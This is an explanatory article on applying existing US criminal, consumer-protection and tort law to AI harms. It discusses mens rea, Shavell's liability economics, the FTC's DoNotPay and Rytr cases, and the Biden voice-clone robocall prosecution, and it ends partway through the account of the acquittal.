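# Using Existing Criminal and Civil Law Against AI Harms, and Its Limits

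## What it means to rely on existing law

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), "existing law" means general criminal and civil law that was not written for AI, such as fraud and hacking statutes, consumer protection, defamation, anti-discrimination law, and negligence. AI-specific law, such as the European Union's AI Act, imposes duties that apply because a system is AI. A government facing a new harm from AI can prosecute and sue under existing law, write new law, or do both. The choice depends largely on how well the old legal categories fit the new facts.

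In April 2023, four US agencies took the position that existing laws apply to AI. They were the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices; the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau; the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work; and the Civil Rights Division of the Department of Justice. Lina Khan, then the chair of the FTC, said in its announcement, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The agencies' joint statement concerned "automated systems". According to *Key U.S. Enforcement Agencies Commit to Enforcement of Existing Laws* (2023), a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the term covered any software, AI or not, that people use to automate work, complete tasks or make decisions.

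A year later the pledge grew to nine agencies. The Department of Justice's *Five New Federal Agencies Join Justice Department in Pledge* names the new members as the departments of Education, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, and Labor. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (Department of Justice, 2024), which all nine signed, gives examples of how existing law applies to AI. A lender that rejects an applicant must give accurate and specific reasons, even if its model is opaque. The FTC had already banned one company from using AI facial recognition for surveillance. Bloomberg Law identified the company as Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose system, the FTC said, wrongly flagged many women and people of colour as shoplifters.

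According to a note at the end of the 2024 statement, the document creates no rights or obligations and "is not enforceable". The agencies were describing powers they already had. The idea of relying on existing law outlasted the Biden administration. Reuters' *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations* (2026) quotes the new attorney general telling reporters that "there's a lot of criminal laws" for AI. In December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' AI compliance. Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026) reports that the department declined to act as a "general regulator".

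### What a prosecutor must prove

Criminal law is the hardest part of existing law to apply, because a prosecutor has to prove every element of an offence beyond a reasonable doubt. The US Congressional Research Service's *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024) separates the prohibited act from the mental state. The act can be something the defendant did or a legal duty the defendant failed to carry out.

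Some offences also require a result, such as a death in homicide. The prosecutor must then prove causation, which means showing that the death would not have happened without the defendant's act and that the two are connected closely enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible. Causation is more complicated when another person's choice comes between the defendant's act and the harm, as when a user reads an answer from a company's chatbot and then decides to commit a crime.

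The mental state, or *mens rea*, is what the defendant must have known, intended or recklessly ignored. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) explains the usual levels using an example with a customer, a glass and a crowded rooftop restaurant. The same levels can be applied to a hypothetical AI case. A developer (the company that builds an AI model or product) sells an AI agent, a system that takes actions on computers with little step-by-step human direction. The agent is supposed to pay customers' bills, but it empties some of their accounts.

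- Intention, which US codes often call purpose: the customer throws the glass in order to hit someone below. The developer built the agent in order to take the money.
- Knowledge: the customer drops the glass into the crowd without aiming at anyone, practically certain that it will hit somebody. The developer only wants sales but is practically certain that the agent will drain some accounts.
- Recklessness: the customer leaves the glass on the ledge, aware of a substantial risk that it will fall on someone. The developer's own tests showed a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and it released the agent anyway.
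- Negligence: the customer leaves the glass on the ledge without noticing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The developer never ran the tests that a careful company would have run.

The mental state a prosecutor must prove depends on the offence. Federal law has no uniform definitions of mental states, and Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, first asks whether a given statute requires one at all. The wire fraud statute, one of those prosecutors would most naturally use against AI scams, covers intentional participation in a scheme to defraud. That easily includes a person who clones a voice to trick a pensioner, but not a company whose chatbot tells customers something false if nobody there meant to deceive them, however careless the company was. A small group of strict liability offences requires no guilty mind. They mostly concern things like explosives and toxic substances,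 whose obvious danger puts people on notice that regulation is likely. A legislature could add some uses of AI to that group, but it would then be writing AI-specific law.

Executives often defend themselves by saying that they did not know. That defence can fail if they were wilfully blind, meaning that they deliberately avoided learning a fact they believed was probably true. For many offences, wilful blindness counts as knowledge. An executive who suspects that the bill-paying agent is draining accounts, and cancels an audit to avoid finding out, may be as guilty as one who read the audit. Someone who never suspected anything is at most negligent, even if a more alert manager would have seen the problem.

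A company has no mind, so federal courts attribute to it the acts and mental states of its staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 overview, *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a company is guilty of a crime if an officer, employee or agent committed it within the scope of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This holds even if the company had told the person not to do it. Many state codes are narrower and may require misconduct by senior managers. The law is less certain when no single employee knew enough to be guilty and the prosecutor wants to combine what several of them knew. Knowledge could easily be split this way at an AI developer, where one team may know of a flaw and another may know which customers it exposes.

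The definition of a "person" that courts use for most federal crimes lists individuals, companies, partnerships and similar bodies, but not software. When an AI agent does something that would be a crime if an employee did it, the prosecutor would ordinarily still have to find a person who committed the offence. Under one doctrine, courts can convict corporate officials without proof that they knew of a violation, because they had the responsibility and authority to prevent it. Courts developed this doctrine under regulatory statutes such as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so it depends on a legislature having already written safety rules for the product.

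A convicted company can face fines, restitution to victims, confiscation of property, probation and bans on certain kinds of business. Individuals can go to prison. The Justice Department decides whether to bring federal charges, and courts rarely review that choice. Corporate cases seldom reach trial; most end in a guilty plea or an agreement to defer prosecution.

### Civil claims and who can bring them

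Civil claims are easier to prove than criminal charges. The claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence, and many civil claims don't require a guilty mind. The five civil claims that matter most for AI differ in who can bring them.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Who can bring it | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
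| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused harm | The injured person, or the family after a death | Damages |
| Product liability | A defect in design or manufacture, or a missing warning, made a product unsafe and caused harm | The injured person, or the family after a death | Damages |
| Consumer protection | A business practice was unfair or deceptive | The FTC, state attorneys general and, under many state laws, consumers | Injunctions, refunds, civil penalties |
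| Anti-discrimination law | A decision treated someone worse because of a protected trait or, under some statutes, had an unjustified disparate impact on a protected group | The person who lost out, or an agency such as the EEOC | Damages, back pay, injunctions |
| Defamation | The defendant communicated a false statement of fact about the claimant to someone else, was at fault, and harmed the claimant's reputation | The person or company concerned | Damages |

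A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state and can sue companies on the public's behalf. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if no one intended it.

Negligence law already has a small precedent involving AI. *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (Chisholm, 2026) cites a 2024 ruling in which a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada negligent over a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

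Product liability is less settled, partly because courts developed it for physical goods. Courts are now weighing claims of defective design and failure to warn against AI companies. *First, Do No Harm*, a 2023 proposal on digital products, would have legislators name algorithmic harm as a type of product defect and widen the duty of care so that developers must foresee and prevent such harm. It treats this as an enhancement of existing liability law, which implies some doubt that the current rules are enough on their own.

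Public enforcers can obtain orders that go well beyond compensation. The FTC has made firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. Destroying an algorithm could cost an AI company more than a fine.

Most of these claims impose liability only after someone has been harmed, when a court orders payment or punishment. Existing law also imposes some duties before any harm occurs, such as testing, licensing or reporting. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, has recommended treating some AI tools for clinical decisions as medical devices. A legislature could also write an AI-specific statute that only imposes liability. Whether the law should be general or AI-specific is therefore a separate question from whether it should act before or after harm, although people who argue about one are often arguing about the other.

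### Liability and regulation compared

The standard economic treatment of the question of timing is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), a working paper by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984. Shavell compared lawsuits with safety regulation and named four factors for choosing between them: whether private parties or the state know more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer will face a suit, and administrative cost.

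*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives a version of the underlying model. A firm spends an amount *x* on care, and the probability *p(x)* of an accident with harm *h* falls as *x* rises. Society wants to minimise the total cost, *x + p(x)h*. If the firm always pays for the harm it causes (strict liability, in the civil sense), it bears that total itself and so chooses the level of care that minimises it. If the firm pays only when a court finds it negligent, and the court sets the standard of care at that same level, the firm meets the standard because doing so costs less than paying for the harm. Under either rule, the firm takes the best level of care without an official telling it what to do.

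Suppose a firm's product has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, for an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A precaution that removes the risk costs $60,000, so it is worth taking. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm will take it.

Now suppose that half of such harms are never proved in court, perhaps because victims cannot tell what caused their loss. The firm expects to pay $50,000 a year, less than the $60,000 cost of the precaution, so it skips the precaution. The precaution would pay for itself only if the chance of liability were at least 60%.

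Suppose instead that victims can prove every case but the firm has only $4 million. It cannot lose more than it has, so it expects to pay at most $40,000, and it skips the precaution again. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A firm with less than $6 million would make the same choice.

Courts can correct the first of these failures by raising damages. If the chance of liability is *q*, damages of *h/q* raise the expected payment to the full expected harm. In this example, awards would rise from $10 million to $20 million. Higher damages do not affect a firm with $4 million, which cannot pay even the original award. Shavell lists other responses for such firms, including minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and criminal liability.

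A regulator could order the precaution, whatever the firm's assets and however poor the victims' evidence. But the regulator has to know the numbers. If the true chance of an accident were 0.5%, the expected loss would be $50,000, and the order would waste $10,000 a year at every firm that obeyed it. Administrative cost also tends to favour liability. Without the precaution, 1,000 such firms would have about ten accidents a year on average, so courts would handle ten disputes, while an inspectorate might have to visit 1,000 firms. But each dispute is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

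Small losses create another gap. A victim who has lost $200 will not spend $5,000 on a lawsuit, even if the firm could have prevented the loss for $2. Public enforcers matter most here because the FTC or a state attorney general can bring one case over thousands of small losses.

Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident and that direct regulation suits many serious hazards to health and the environment. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that either tool can be better than the other and that using both is generally better than using one.

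AI harms fall on both sides of that line. The Air Canada customer knew what had happened, could prove it and was suing a company that could pay. A catastrophic accident, however, might exceed the assets of even a very large developer, and *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) observes that earlier research on AI liability had largely ignored losses on that scale. The paper also cites work finding that developers tend to be the parties who can avoid harm most cheaply, which is a reason to put more liability on them. A further weakness of negligence for AI is that courts examine how carefully a firm acted, but seldom how much of the risky activity it should have undertaken. Shavell gives research and development as an example of conduct that is hard to fit into the standard. A jury can decide whether a developer tested a model properly, but is much less likely to decide whether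 the developer should have trained it.

### The arguments on each side

Supporters of existing law say that it applies regardless of the technology used. Chisholm, writing for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, illustrates this with antitrust law, which forbids price-fixing by handshake or by algorithm, and identity-theft statutes, which cover a cloned voice as well as a stolen card. The argument is persuasive for offences defined by what a person did and why, but weaker where software acted and no employee had the required mental state.

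Supporters of relying on existing law also argue that it already applies, while new rules take time and may be badly drafted. Chisholm, who notes that the EU is delaying parts of its AI Act, prefers to let thousands of judges learn from real disputes. On this view, new rules are acceptable if lawmakers can name a danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to the problem. But even when a statute already applies, a judgment may take years.

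Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation argued that AI should carry no special burden. Responding to the 2023 pledge in a piece published by ITIF, a technology policy think tank, Omaar agreed that the agencies needed no new civil rights laws but wanted them to treat human and automated decisions alike. Omaar feared that a hunt for biased algorithms would distract from older causes of unfairness, such as a bail system in which getting out of jail depends on a defendant's money, with or without a risk-scoring tool.

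Critics reply that lawsuits come too late. According to *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski hold that rules set in advance let a society decide collectively how AI systems are designed, and so prevent harms that courts could only compensate for. Some harms may also stay latent for years, during which nobody has an injury to sue over.

Another complaint is that existing law is uncertain, and it does not come only from people who want more regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, handles much of the conduct AI will bring reasonably well. But it objects to making the most advanced developers liable for what their customers do, because judges and juries would define the standard of care case by case, and a developer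 might learn what it should have done only after losing a lawsuit.

The effect of existing law also depends on whether enforcers choose to use it. In Shavell's framework, the chance that an injurer escapes suit is a reason against relying on liability, and when the claimant is a public body, that chance depends partly on the body's policy. EPIC had used testimony, complaints and formal comments to press agencies to apply their existing powers to algorithmic harm, which would have been unnecessary if enforcement were automatic. The same objection applies to AI-specific rules if nobody carries out inspections or imposes fines.

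Several scholars would keep liability at the centre but change how it works. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) criticises the AI Act's duties on data quality and human oversight, and proposes instead to divide liability carefully between developers and deployers, the people or organisations that put AI systems to use. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds existing liability regimes inadequate for AI but also questions whether rules set in advance can anticipate every harm. It describes reforms under which a court would presume an AI system defective unless the developer or deployer proved otherwise. In the worked example, a presumption that raised the chance of liability from 50% to 70% would raise the firm's expected payment to $70,000, so the firm would buy the $60,000 precaution. Liability would still arise only after harm occurred, but a presumption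 that applied only to AI would be AI-specific law.

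## Deceptive AI products: the Federal Trade Commission, DoNotPay and Rytr

Existing law is easiest to apply to AI when a company lies about what its AI product can do. The wrong is the false claim itself, so nobody has to decide who is responsible for the software's behaviour. In the United States, the FTC brings such cases under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

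### The tests for deception and unfairness

Under Section 5, a company deceives consumers if its statement or omission is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, draws this test from federal appeals court decisions and notes that the FTC need not show that the company fooled any particular consumer. Ferguson was then one of the agency's five commissioners and later became its chairman.

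The FTC does not have to prove intent, so it can act against a careless company that would be hard to charge with wire fraud. A claim can also be deceptive because the company had no reasonable evidence for it when it made the claim. The FTC can therefore win an AI case by showing that the company never checked how well its model performs, without measuring the performance itself.

Unfairness covers harmful conduct even if it deceives no one. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial harm, they cannot reasonably avoid that harm, and any benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The Rite Aid case fits this test, since shoppers could do little to avoid the store's facial recognition. Commissioners have more room to disagree about unfairness than about deception because they must weigh harm against benefits.

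### Operation AI Comply

On 25 September 2024, the FTC (2024) announced five actions under the name Operation AI Comply. Three of them concerned companies that sold online shops as an investment:

- **Ascend Ecom** charged customers tens of thousands of dollars to open shops on sites such as Amazon and Walmart, and required them to spend tens of thousands more on stock. It promised that its AI tools would bring a five-figure monthly income by the second year. The FTC put customers' losses at $25 million or more.
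- **Ecommerce Empire Builders** sold training for almost $2,000 and ready-made shops for as much as $35,000. It advertised earnings of $10,000 a month, for which, the FTC said, it had no evidence.
- **FBA Machine** told customers that its AI-assisted shops were "risk-free". Its owner had sold a similar scheme as Passive Scaling and changed the name after customers demanded refunds and sued. The FTC had filed this case in June and alleged losses of more than $15.9 million.

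All five commissioners voted for all three cases, and in each one a federal court temporarily halted the business and put a receiver in charge of it. The law would have applied in the same way if the advertisements had never mentioned AI, though mentioning it made an old kind of scheme easier to sell.

The other two actions were against DoNotPay and Rytr, which sold working AI tools.

### DoNotPay

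DoNotPay, a company based in London, sold American consumers a subscription for $36 every two months. It called the service "the world's first robot lawyer" and said it could sue anyone at the press of a button and write "ironclad" demand letters. Its website displayed a quotation, supposedly from the *Los Angeles Times*, that compared the robot's work favourably with that of human lawyers. The FTC's *Complaint* against DoNotPay traces the quotation to a high-school student's opinion piece on a part of the newspaper's website where young people post their writing.

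The service did much less. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault typed a short phrase about the incident. If the customer added questions or details, the chatbot replied with a stock message about account settings. It then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a lawsuit could be costly. Another feature was supposed to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but according to the FTC, it performed no such check.

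The FTC's charge rested largely on DoNotPay's lack of evidence for its claims. The company had built the service from a language-processing model, chatbot software and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, none of which had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of American law. Its employees had not tested the quality of most of the legal documents and advice, and it had no lawyers to do so. The FTC could therefore charge that the central claim, that the service worked like a human lawyer, was false or unsubstantiated, without having to establish how far the chatbot fell short of a competent lawyer.

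The State Bar of California had already tried to stop the advertising. In November 2021 it began investigating whether DoNotPay was practising law without a licence. Two months later the chief executive promised to drop the "robot lawyer" description, but the company was still using it after the bar sent a cease-and-desist notice in June 2023.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC voted 5–0 to approve the final order in January 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, roughly what 900 subscribers would pay in a year, and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For at least 20 years, the company may not claim that its service works like a lawyer or any other professional unless it has competent and reliable evidence. This evidence must come from tests or studies that qualified people have conducted objectively,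 using methods the profession accepts.

The order regulates DoNotPay's claims but not the quality of its product, so the company could sell a poor robot lawyer if it described the product honestly. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) supported the case as an application of the honesty rules that bind every industry, and wrote that Congress had not given the FTC power to regulate AI as such.

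### Rytr

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 settings for different kinds of text, including emails, blogs and product descriptions. One setting, "Testimonial & Review", wrote customer reviews. The FTC's *Complaint* against Rytr describes a session in which a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The tool produced a review in the voice of a delighted owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat, although the user had supplied none of those details.

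Subscribers who paid $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews. According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers had generated more than 10,000 each. One had generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another over 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

The FTC accused Rytr of supplying its customers with the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, rather than of making a false claim about its own product. It also called the service unfair because large numbers of fake reviews would harm honest competitors and shoppers, who could not tell them from real ones. The FTC saw little or no legitimate use for the review setting. Rytr, which had already withdrawn the setting, agreed to an order banning it from selling any service dedicated to, or promoted as, generating reviews. The commissioners voted three to two, with Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting.

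The means-and-instrumentalities theory dates to a 1922 Supreme Court decision against Winsted Hosiery, a clothing company that falsely labelled its garments as wool. The shops that bought them knew the truth, so the company argued that it had deceived nobody. The Court held it responsible because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers. The FTC later used the theory against makers of punch boards for illegal lotteries and against organisers of pyramid schemes, who gave recruits false sales material to repeat.

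Ferguson argued that the suppliers in those cases had either made the false statements themselves or sold something with no honest use. Rytr had done neither, since a customer could use the tool to draft an accurate review. Ferguson read the law as holding the seller of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses liable only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it unlawfully. Otherwise, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be liable too. He compared the case to the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on Betamax video recorders, which people could use to copy television programmes illegally. The Court held that selling a machine with substantial lawful uses did not violate copyright.

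The FTC had recently accepted much the same point. It had planned to prohibit supplying the means of impersonating a business or a government agency, but commenters warned that this would cover suppliers who did not know what their customers were doing. In 2024 it left the provision out of its final rule and proposed a new version that applied only to suppliers who knew, or had reason to know, that what they supplied would be used for impersonation.

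Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, focused on unfairness. Holyoak argued that the FTC had not shown that anyone had posted a single Rytr review, so the injury was speculative, and that it had failed to weigh the benefits. Even an inaccurate draft could be useful. For example, a dog owner who read in a draft that a shampoo reduced shedding might remember that the dog had started to shed more, and say so in the review. Holyoak also objected to testing a doubtful theory in a settlement, because no judge would examine it but other companies might still change their behaviour in response.

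Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, backed the case because fake reviews distort markets, while the SIIA, a software industry association, asked the FTC to withdraw the order, warning that it would discourage companies from offering tools with many uses. The majority replied to its critics in letters that the FTC (2024) sent when it finalised the order that December. It pointed to the huge numbers of reviews and the minimal input each one needed, and denied that every company offering a review generator was breaking the law.

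A year later the FTC set the order aside by two votes to none, with only Ferguson, by then chairman, and Mark Meador voting. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC reasoned that the original complaint had not described a violation of Section 5, because it never alleged that Rytr knew or had reason to know that customers were using the reviews to deceive anyone. Without a violation, the FTC concluded, the order protected nobody and therefore placed an undue burden on AI innovation. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the FTC to review its past orders for such burdens, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the decision as the agency's first action under that plan.

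The dissenters were right that the complaint lacked an essential link, but the usage records could have supported a narrower case. It is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to generate 83,000 reviews of moving services, and the figures came from Rytr's own files. The FTC could have alleged that Rytr had reason to know what its heaviest users were doing. Instead, it challenged the feature itself and obtained a ban that also denied the feature to customers who wanted help with one truthful review.

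### Liability for a general-purpose tool

The commissioners disagreed partly about what counted as the product. The majority examined one Rytr setting, labelled for reviews, and saw little legitimate use for it. A general chatbot can write a fake review just as easily, but it also has many lawful uses, so a test based on the absence of legitimate uses would almost never cover it.

The 2025 order recognises at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable for someone else's deception:

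- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to violate Section 5.

For the developer of a general-purpose model, knowledge is the most realistic of the three grounds. What a developer knows depends on how closely it monitors its customers, so requiring actual knowledge would reward developers for not monitoring them. The "reason to know" standard reduces that incentive, much as the doctrine of wilful blindness does in criminal law. Customers who publish fake reviews remain liable for their own deception, but finding thousands of anonymous reviewers is harder than suing the company that sold them the tool.

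No court ruled on the theory behind the Rytr case. The company consented to the order and to its removal, and a future commission with a different majority could bring a similar case.

### Limits on refunds, penalties and orders

The FTC has less power to recover money than to stop a practice. For decades it went directly to federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which provides for injunctions, and asked judges to order refunds as well. The Supreme Court unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that Section 13(b) allows a court to stop future misconduct but not to order repayment of past gains. A lower court in that case had ordered Scott Tucker, who ran a payday lending business, to pay $1.27 billion.

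Section 19 of the Act still allows refunds. If a company has broken a specific FTC rule, the agency can sue for refunds directly. Otherwise it must first win an administrative case and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC can use its rule on business opportunities against sellers of online shops, and Midpage's *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend Capventures Inc* (2025) lists that rule and Section 19 among the legal grounds of the Ascend case. The complaint against DoNotPay alleged only a violation of Section 5, so the FTC would have faced the slower administrative route if DoNotPay had not agreed to pay.

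The FTC generally cannot seek civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek them, at more than $50,000 per violation, if a company breaches an existing order, knowingly breaks a rule, or continues conduct it knows the agency has already ruled unlawful in another case. The FTC has sent companies formal notices of such rulings on money-making schemes and testimonials. A new type of false AI claim may not fit any of these categories.

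This weakens deterrence, for the reason Shavell gave. Suppose a company makes $1 million from a false claim and has a 50% chance of escaping the FTC. If the worst outcome is a full refund, the company can expect, on average, to repay $500,000 and keep the other $500,000. A penalty on top of the refund could remove that profit.

FTC orders also bind one company at a time. DoNotPay's order covers the company, its successors and people who knowingly act with it, but a rival could launch another "robot lawyer" without breaching it. In the Rytr case, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to require impact assessments and records of training data. The FTC declined, replying that such terms went beyond the scope of the matter. Imposing those duties across the industry would require a rule or a statute.

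### The FTC's cases in 2025 and 2026

The FTC continued to pursue false claims about AI after the change of administration in January 2025. It obtained permanent bans against the operators of Ascend Ecom and FBA Machine, and an August 2025 update to *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (Werner, 2024) reports the same outcome for Ecommerce Empire Builders. In March 2025 the FTC sued another seller of online shops, Click Profit, whose operators agreed to leave the industry and surrender cash, real estate and other property. Shortly before the change of administration, the agency had also finalised an order that stopped IntelliVision from making deceptive claims about its facial recognition software.

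In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised settlements with Cox Media Group and two other firms over an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". Two months later it began sending refunds to customers of Cleo AI, a cash advance app. According to *FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers* (2026), that case concerned misleading promises about cash advances and subscriptions that were hard to cancel. The FTC's charges did not depend on how the company's AI worked.

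The FBA Machine sums below come from Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Shuts Down AI-Driven Business Opportunity Scheme*, and the Click Profit sums come from PPC Land's *FTC settles with e-commerce scheme operators in massive fraud case*.

| Case | Subject of the alleged deception | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend Ecom | Income from AI-powered online shops | At least $25 million in alleged losses |
| FBA Machine | Income from AI-powered online shops | More than $15 million taken from customers |
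| Click Profit | Income from AI-powered online shops | At least $14 million in losses; judgments of $7.3 million and $13.6 million |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms | An AI-powered marketing service | $930,000 in payments |
| Cleo AI | Cash advances and cancellation of subscriptions | More than $15.8 million in refunds |

Only the Cleo AI figure is money being returned to consumers. Alleged losses and court judgments can be much larger than what the FTC collects, especially if the operators have already spent the money.

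Most of these cases use the theory that succeeded against DoNotPay, that a company made a false or unsupported claim about its own product. When the FTC set aside the Rytr order, it said it would continue to act against companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do, and against anyone who uses AI to break the law. It still accepts means-and-instrumentalities liability where the supplier knew or should have known of the deception. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) reports that the FTC has also proposed to extend the deception theory to developers that alter their models' outputs to comply with state AI laws without clearly disclosing it.

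## Impersonation and fraud: the cloned Biden voice in New Hampshire

People who use AI to impersonate someone usually mean to deceive, but the best-known American case shows that a prosecution can still fail for other reasons. In January 2024 Steve Kramer, a political consultant, sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a phone message imitating President Joe Biden's voice. He admitted arranging the calls. A federal agency fined him $6 million, a jury acquitted him of 22 criminal charges, and a federal court ordered him to pay three voters a total of $22,500.

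### The calls and how investigators traced them

Kramer wrote the script himself and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. At 8:57 a.m. on Saturday 20 January, he emailed it to an acquaintance who knew how to use AI software. NHPR (2024), the state's public radio station, names the acquaintance as Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician. Carpenter used a voice-cloning service from Eleven Labs and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. The recording cost $150, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer.

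The message urged Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" and stay away from Tuesday's presidential primary, although people could vote in both. Kramer hired a company called Voice Broadcasting to play the message to likely Democratic voters, and by 7:12 on Sunday evening it had placed 9,581 calls. He also told the company to spoof the caller ID, displaying the telephone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign for voters to write Biden's name on the ballot. Confused voters began calling Sullivan that evening.

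The companies that carried the calls could identify who had sent them, although Kramer had told Carpenter that nobody could trace the calls because he had spoofed them. Spoofing changes only the number that recipients see. An industry group that traces illegal robocalls identified Lingo Telecom as the first carrier. Lingo named Life Corporation as its customer, and Life named Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, and Voice Broadcasting's client, Kramer. Life's response to the FCC's subpoena is dated 7 February, 17 days after the calls. Carpenter told his story to the press on 23 February, and Kramer publicly accepted responsibility three days later.

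This trail led to Kramer without any analysis of the recording. Investigators would have followed the same steps if he had hired a human impressionist.

### The ruling on AI voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. On 8 February 2024, the FCC ruled unanimously that this wording covers AI-generated voices. The FCC (2024) said the ruling would give state attorneys general new tools against voice-cloning scams.

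The ruling made little difference to Kramer's position, because he used a recording and the Act covers recordings of any voice, real or synthetic. It matters more for a caller who speaks live through a cloned voice. Inside Global Tech (2024) notes that the restrictions apply even when a live agent controls what the voice says.

Political calls may still fall outside the Act. The law firm Cooley, in *FCC* (2024), noted that the Act has many exemptions, including some for noncommercial calls, and doubted that the ruling would stop people from faking voices in election campaigns. It also reported that most parties thought the FCC had only confirmed what the law already meant.

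The FCC's interpretation has since lost some of its authority. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that federal trial courts need not defer to the agency's reading of the Act. According to ZwillGen's *The Rest is Still Unwritten* (2026), courts increasingly rely on the statute's text. The FCC's view of AI voices should hold up better than most under that approach, since a computer-generated voice is "artificial" in the ordinary sense of the word.

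### The fine and the settlement with Lingo

The FCC fined Kramer under a different statute, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which prohibits knowingly displaying misleading caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. A violation does not depend on what the caller says, so the FCC did not have to show that the cloned voice was illegal. The FCC treated the voice as further evidence of his intent.

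Kramer's knowledge was easy to prove because he had looked up Sullivan's number in campaign finance records and told investigators that choosing it was "a deliberate move". The FCC found that he meant to trick voters out of voting by giving them false information in Biden's voice, and to harm Sullivan by sending her a stream of complaints. The Act does not require that any voter was deceived. The finding about Sullivan would hold even if the primary had no legal significance, which became important at his trial.

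The FCC checked 3,000 of the calls and set a base penalty of $1,000 for each. It then doubled the rate because the conduct was intentional, egregious and harmful, bringing the total to $6 million. At that rate, Kramer would have owed about $19 million for all 9,581 calls. He never replied substantively to the charges, so nobody tested the agency's findings against a defence.

Lingo's case concerned its duties as a telephone company. JD Supra reports that Lingo had wrongly given the calls the highest level of caller ID verification. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, and in August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to do more thorough checks on its customers and their right to use a number. These rules impose duties before any harm occurs, but they are not AI-specific law because they apply to all calls.

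### Why the jury acquitted Kramer

New Hampshire charged Kramer in May 2024 with one count of voter suppression and one of impersonating a candidate for each of 13 people who received the call. By the trial in June 2025, 11 counts of each remained. Voter suppression carried up to seven years in prison per count, and impersonation up to one year.

The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) quotes both statutes. A person commits voter suppression by "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter another person from voting" on fraudulent, deceptive, misleading or spurious grounds. The impersonation offence applies to anyone who places a telephone call and "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office" during it. Neither statute mentions AI or requires the deception to succeed.

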